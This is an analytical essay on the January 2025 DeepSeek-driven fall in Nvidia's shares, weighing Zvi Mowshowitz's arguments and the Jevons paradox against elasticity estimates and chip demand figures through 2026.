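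Daniel Eth, an AI researcher, thought chip stocks would have risen if newspapers had reported that AI progress was not stalling, instead of that AI no longer needed many chips. Nobody can test this, but it fits how widely people misread the $5.5 million figure, and it is close to Mowshowitz's own view. Others put more weight on where the news came from. Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, wrote that if a poorly funded university lab in the Midwest had made the same discoveries, everyone would have called it a great week for AI and copied the discoveries.

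### When a fall would have been rational

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, made the most careful case for selling, without fully endorsing it. He started from the belief that the world spends far more on inference than on training. On that view, the fact that bigger training runs still produce better models matters much less than whether people can get better answers by using more compute on each question. In January 2025 it was not clear that they could do so without limit. Reasoning models benefited from extra thinking only up to the amount their training had prepared them for. OpenAI's o3 had apparently gained on some tests by producing a thousand answers and choosing the most common. Agents still needed a competent person watching them, so human attention limited how much compute they could usefully be given.

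Suppose none of that improved. A model could then either do a task with a fixed amount of compute or not do it at all, and ten times as much compute would not help. If DeepSeek cut the fixed amount by a factor of ten, demand for chips would fall unless people found about ten times as much work for the models. Lower prices and private use would create some new work, but Ruthenis saw no guarantee that it would be enough.

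Mowshowitz had anticipated this on the Monday. He agreed that the opposite conclusion follows if AI is close to a limit and has a fixed set of uses. But he thought anyone who believed this had ignored both AGI and what existing models could already do. In his view, even if nothing better than R1 appeared for another ten years, people would still buy a great many Nvidia chips. A commenter who answered Ruthenis said that selling made sense as a bet that no one would get models better than about V3's quality for two or three years.

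That bet lost badly, since both models and agents improved a lot in 2025 and 2026. But it wasn't foolish in January 2025, when many serious people doubted that agents would work soon. The sellers only needed to think the bet was somewhat more likely to be right than they had the week before.

### The share price afterwards

Mowshowitz wrote that Nvidia's 8.8% rise on Tuesday had won back half of its losses, but the rise recovered only about 43% of them, because the percentage gain was on a lower price. After Wednesday's fall, the shares were again about 14% below their level before the crash. They fell further in early April 2025, when Trump's much wider tariffs hit the markets. Nvidia then closed about a fifth below its 27 January close, which gave anyone who had bought on the day of the DeepSeek crash good reason to doubt the decision.

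A year after the crash, Nvidia's shares were 58% above their 27 January close and about 31% above their price before the crash. Quartz later put the company's value at more than $5 trillion, up from about $2.9 trillion at the close on 27 January.

A later rise in Nvidia's share price doesn't prove that Mowshowitz was right, because the lower price could have been correct given what investors knew at the time. Suppose investors think there is a 90% chance that demand for chips booms and Nvidia is worth $4 trillion, and a 10% chance that it doesn't and Nvidia is worth $1 trillion. They should value the company at $3.7 trillion. If news then cuts the chance of a boom to 70%, the right value is $3.1 trillion, a fall of 16%. If the boom comes anyway, Nvidia's value will rise to $4 trillion, and the people who sold will seem to have been wrong even though they judged the odds correctly.

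Nvidia's price a year later also reflects much other news, about earnings, export rules and new models, and it may itself be wrong. Quartz reported that Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, saw Nvidia as the symbol of an overbuilt AI boom. Nvidia called its business "economically sound". If Burry is right, the later price was too high, and we can't use it to judge whether the January sell-off was a mistake.

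Tuesday's rebound is better evidence, because less had happened since Monday's fall and the main new development, the tariff threat, was bad for Nvidia. The rebound suggests that a good part of the fall was an overreaction. But if the market had moved the wrong way, a correction should have lifted the stock above its price before the fall, and more than half of the loss remained.

### DeepSeek's later releases

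DeepSeek released an improved R1, called R1-0528, on 28 May 2025, and Nvidia's shares rose about 4%. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Mowshowitz suggested that this might be the strongest argument yet that January's reaction had been massively overblown, or even in the wrong direction. He was also struck by how little anyone seemed to care. The original R1 had supposedly cost investors a trillion dollars, yet hours after the new release nobody outside DeepSeek appeared to have run a full set of tests on its successor, which a hedge fund could easily afford to do.

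The 4% move is weak evidence. Nvidia published its quarterly results on the evening of the same day, and those are a much more obvious reason for its shares to move. R1-0528 was also a modest upgrade. It scored 76% on graduate-level science questions in Epoch AI's tests, up from 72% for the first R1 and behind 84% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The calm response to it therefore doesn't tell us how investors should have responded to a more surprising model.

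Looking back on 27 January in the same post, he wrote that the turmoil had made "remarkably little fundamental sense" and that events had shown it to be rather silly. He now put more weight on luck and timing. DeepSeek had released R1 just before a run of new American models, at an early stage of reasoning training when a small budget could still achieve a lot, and alongside a free app that showed users the model's reasoning. He thought it was very clear within two weeks that the American labs were still ahead. He also conceded to his opponents that a lot of the market reaction might have been insider trading on Trump's announcements after all, though he gave no new evidence for this.

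He wanted to see DeepSeek's next major models before drawing firmer conclusions. On the day of the crash he wrote that he fully expected a V4 and an R2 in 2025, and that they would far surpass V3 and R1. Neither appeared that year. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December, and V4 came in 2026. His forecast was wrong, but the delay fits his wider argument. In the R1-0528 post he had said that a long wait for R2 would be revealing, and that a disappointing R2 would be strong evidence that the January panic was an overreaction. The delay counts mainly against the fear that DeepSeek was about to overtake the American labs. It has much less bearing on the question that mattered to Nvidia's shareholders, which was how many chips the world would buy.

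## Whether cheaper AI means more chips: the Jevons argument and the record to 2026

Mowshowitz's case that Nvidia should have risen depends on whether cheaper AI leads people to buy more chips. The idea comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about Britain's coal supply by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. James Watt's steam engine did the same work as earlier engines with less coal, yet coal consumption soared, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*. Steam power had become cheap enough for many more businesses to use. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox.

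Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the Jevons argument to AI as the market fell. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, predicting that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres, so Nadella had good reason to want investors to believe this. Mowshowitz quoted him and agreed, though he said the effect isn't really a paradox.

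### Mowshowitz's version

Mowshowitz argued in Monday's post and on the Bloomberg podcast that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. Reasoning models such as R1 give better answers when they use more compute on a question, so users have a reason to buy more of it. When the price falls tenfold, questions that cost too much to ask become worth asking. Laboratories need chips for research as well as for serving users, and he thought that using them to reach the best models first would be "one of the few things that matters". He saw no limit nearby to what people would want AI to do. He wrote that if he ran Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, he would want as many chips as he could get, even more than before.

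On Wednesday Mowshowitz asked whether companies should abandon their plans for giant data centres, and answered, "No. Of course not. We'll need more." He quoted the bank Morgan Stanley, whose industry contacts had consistently said that DeepSeek was not affecting plans to buy chips. This is decent evidence about orders in the next few months, but weaker evidence about later ones, because companies had had only two days since the sell-off to reconsider their plans.

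Some of this demand has little to do with the Jevons argument. Laboratories wanted more chips for research before DeepSeek and would have kept wanting them without it. DeepSeek was good news for Nvidia only if its methods made people want more chips than they otherwise would have.

Mowshowitz also added a qualification that makes the argument less important for Nvidia's sales in the short run. He thought the company could have sold every chip it made either way, because of how it had chosen to set prices. Suppose Nvidia can make five million chips and customers want eight million at its price. If demand falls to six million or rises to ten million, Nvidia still sells five million. A moderate fall in demand therefore does not reduce its sales, and extra demand does not increase them until Nvidia raises its prices or its suppliers make more chips. This weakens the case for a rise in the shares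 as well as the case for a fall. The argument still applies to later years, when supply might catch up.

### The condition

The Jevons paradox occurs only if demand responds strongly enough to lower prices. Economists measure that response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) states that in a competitive market, where the price equals the cost of supply, a fall in cost raises total spending on the resource only if the elasticity is greater than one.

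Suppose a new model needs a tenth as many chips for each answer, and the price of an answer also falls tenfold. If the elasticity is e, people buy 10^e times as many answers, and each takes a tenth of the chips:

change in chip use = 10^e ÷ 10 = 10^(e−1)

| Elasticity | Answers bought | Chips used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
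| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as many |

Nadella could be right that AI use would skyrocket, and demand for Nvidia's chips could still fall. With an elasticity of 0.5, people use more than three times as much AI but need about two-thirds fewer chips.

The example assumes that the elasticity stays the same over the whole tenfold fall, that the answers don't improve, that nothing else affects demand, and that there are enough chips to meet demand. It also assumes that sellers pass on exactly what they save. If chips per answer fall tenfold but the price falls only fivefold, chip use rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.43.

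The opposite case supports Mowshowitz's argument. If competition forces a seller such as OpenAI to give up a large markup, the price falls but each answer needs as many chips as before. Any extra use then raises demand for chips, even with an elasticity of 0.5.

The price of the model may also be a small part of what an answer costs. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI models to evaluate work, argues that what matters is the cost of a usable result, including fitting it into a workflow and reviewing it. If a company pays 20 cents for an answer and 80 cents for someone to check it, making the model ten times cheaper cuts the total only from $1 to 82 cents. Even if demand for checked answers has an elasticity of 1.5, the company buys only about 35% more of them, and its chip use falls by about 87%. The Jevons argument is therefore much stronger for AI that can work without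 a person checking each step.

### Objections

One person Mowshowitz quoted on Monday 27 January doubted that the Jevons paradox would apply until agents could run without individual supervision, and asked why the world would need more chips if models became efficient enough for everyone's laptop. Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek was nowhere near that level, and that people who wanted the best results would still use powerful hardware, even if a lot of other AI ran locally. The full R1 needs about 700 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has.

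On Wednesday he added that using all the computing power in personal computers would increase the compute available for AI by only about 10%. This argument is weaker than his first reply, because 10% might cover most everyday requests if models became efficient enough. Running AI at home also doesn't have to hurt Nvidia. He quoted a man who had queued in the cold with more than 100 people for Nvidia's new 5090 graphics card and reported that half of them were talking about running their own AI.

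Mowshowitz had granted that his conclusion would reverse if AI was near a limit, with a fixed set of uses. Epoch AI used the history of computers to show how this could happen. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, while computing became vastly cheaper. After the dot-com crash, spending fell as a share of GDP even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggested that the market had become saturated, as with mobile phones, where a second phone adds little because a person can only use one at a time.

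Epoch AI replied that AI might be different because it could do people's jobs. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of American GDP, and computing hardware about 0.6%. Spending on compute could therefore grow a hundredfold before reaching the amount employers already pay for labour, but only if AI becomes good enough to take over much of that work.

Specialised chips from Nvidia's rivals are a harder problem for Mowshowitz. Even if the Jevons argument is right and demand for compute rises, Nvidia's share of it can fall. He quoted Alex Cheema's comparison of chips that could run DeepSeek's models, in which a gigabyte of memory cost about $312 on Nvidia's H100, $104 on AMD's MI300X and $26 on Apple's M2 Ultra. The comparison overstates Apple's advantage, because its chip moves data at about a quarter of the H100's speed.

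In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed, and better equipment then let each strand carry much more data, which made the surplus worse. Internet traffic kept growing, but after 2001 prices collapsed and several of the companies went bankrupt. Chip suppliers could likewise suffer in a growing market if they expanded faster than demand. DeepSeek's overloaded app suggested that the immediate problem in January 2025 was instead a shortage. A surplus of chips would also clear sooner than one of fibre, which stays useful for decades, but the owners of the chips have only a few years to earn back what they paid.

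### Training

Most of the argument so far concerns inference, but Amodei claimed that the paradox also holds for training. He wrote that more intelligent systems are so valuable that companies typically spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, and that the whole saving goes into smarter models.

Mowshowitz thought this made sense if a model improves by a fixed amount every time a company spends ten times as much. On its own, that assumption supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending adds one unit of quality, and every unit is worth the same amount of money. A discovery that doubles efficiency then adds about 0.3 units at every level of spending. It doesn't change how much the company would gain from spending another million dollars, so the company should spend as much as before and get a better model.

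Spending rises only if each step in quality is worth more than the one before it, or if competition pushes companies to spend more. Both are plausible. A model that can do a whole job is worth much more than one that does most of it and needs a person to finish. But Amodei gave no figures for this, and his company trains models and has to persuade investors to pay for them.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about total spending but warned against the comparison with energy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, because the extra demand is too small to cancel the saving. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money. The effect of efficiency on total use varies, so we can't predict demand for chips from what happened to coal in the nineteenth century.

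Epoch AI relied instead on the history of AI. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the main stage of training had fallen by a factor of about three a year, yet spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold. One reason it gives is that better methods make large training runs more rewarding, and DeepSeek's main innovations in V3 should keep working at larger scales. The other is that cheaper AI encourages companies to use it in place of other things they pay for, especially labour.

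This history shows that spending can rise while methods improve, but not that better methods caused the increase. Models were also becoming more capable and investors more enthusiastic. Spending might have risen even faster if each model had needed more chips.

### Demand for chips since January 2025

Demand for chips has risen sharply since the sell-off. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $35.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the sell-off, and $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The later figure was three times the earlier one and 110% more than a year before.

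There is little sign that Nvidia raised its revenue by making more and cutting prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%, slightly higher than a year before. When a company sells far more without a thinner margin, the most likely reason is that customers want more at any given price. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia had also raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion, and its forecast of still higher sales included no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

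AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) mentions an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. But the buyers' accounts also show spending rising. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, nearly three times their 2024 total. Some of that pays for buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses rather than chips.

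Sales figures don't measure how much more customers would have bought if supply had allowed. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which suggests that supply was still limiting some spending. That fits Mowshowitz's view that Nvidia could sell whatever it made.

Nvidia's growth also suggests that rival chips had not yet hurt it much. Its sales to "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, were $60.1 billion. Its other data-centre sales grew by 195%, which implies growth of about 71% for the hyperscale group. That is a little slower than the 84% rise in the four companies' capital spending, perhaps partly because of their own chips. But the two groups of companies don't match exactly, which could also explain the gap.

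The fibre objection is harder to dismiss. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported strong demand for AI alongside "monstrous" spending, but that doesn't guarantee enough demand in 2028 to pay for everything the companies are building.

### Whether lower prices caused the rise

Many people have treated the boom as proof of the paradox. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called it "Jevons paradox in action" on his blog. Rogelberg reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that the cost of tokens halved in the year to December 2025 and consumption grew by 450%.

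If the lower price had caused all of that growth, Bain's figures would imply an elasticity of about 2.5, easily enough for the paradox. But Bain's analysts also attributed the growth to companies moving to better models instead of keeping the savings, and to agents using more tokens per request as they took on more complex work. With an elasticity of 1.1, halving the price would slightly more than double consumption, and other causes would have to multiply it by another 2.6 to reach Bain's figure.

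Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of about 1.1, and even that probably overstates how strongly the whole market responds to price. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy the same open-weight model from several companies at different prices. A simple comparison across models gave an elasticity of 0.55, but better models cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. Comparing sellers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity raised it to 1.11.

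When one seller cuts its price, much of its new business comes from other sellers and adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. The response for the whole market must therefore be smaller than 1.11, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that their results count against the paradox in the short run. They left the long run open because companies take time to decide how to use AI, which daily price changes can't capture.

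Lisk (2026) estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 for groups of similar models from the same provider. The estimate rose to 1.10 under a different assumption about how many potential customers were not yet buying. Customers can switch between these groups too, so demand across the whole market should again respond less to price.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) has the highest figure, 1.42, and presents it as confirmation of the Jevons paradox. But the figure appears to come from a simulated price cut, so it is a prediction of the paper's model and isn't evidence of how real customers behave.

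| Estimate | Elasticity | Chip use after a tenfold fall, by the formula above |
|---|---|---|
| Lisk, main estimate | 0.78 | 0.60 times |
| Lisk, smaller potential market | 1.10 | 1.26 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred estimate | 1.11 | 1.29 times |
| *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, simulation | 1.42 | 2.63 times |

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning it responds weakly to price. It found some evidence of the Jevons paradox for very cheap, fast models, which people used for many more tasks. Other models that cost almost nothing attracted few users because they weren't reliable enough or didn't suit a particular job.

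Quality seems to have mattered more than price. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat during 2025. Customers used the savings to move to better models. This fits Mowshowitz's argument that people would spend extra compute on better answers, but it fits poorly with the simple version of the Jevons paradox, in which people buy more of the same thing because it costs less.

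Signs of limits on spending had also appeared by 2026. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Some companies had encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible, so part of the growth may not have reflected useful work.

The market studies cover customers who pay to use finished models, mostly developers and businesses. They don't measure whether laboratories spend more when training and research become cheaper, the effect Amodei was most confident about.
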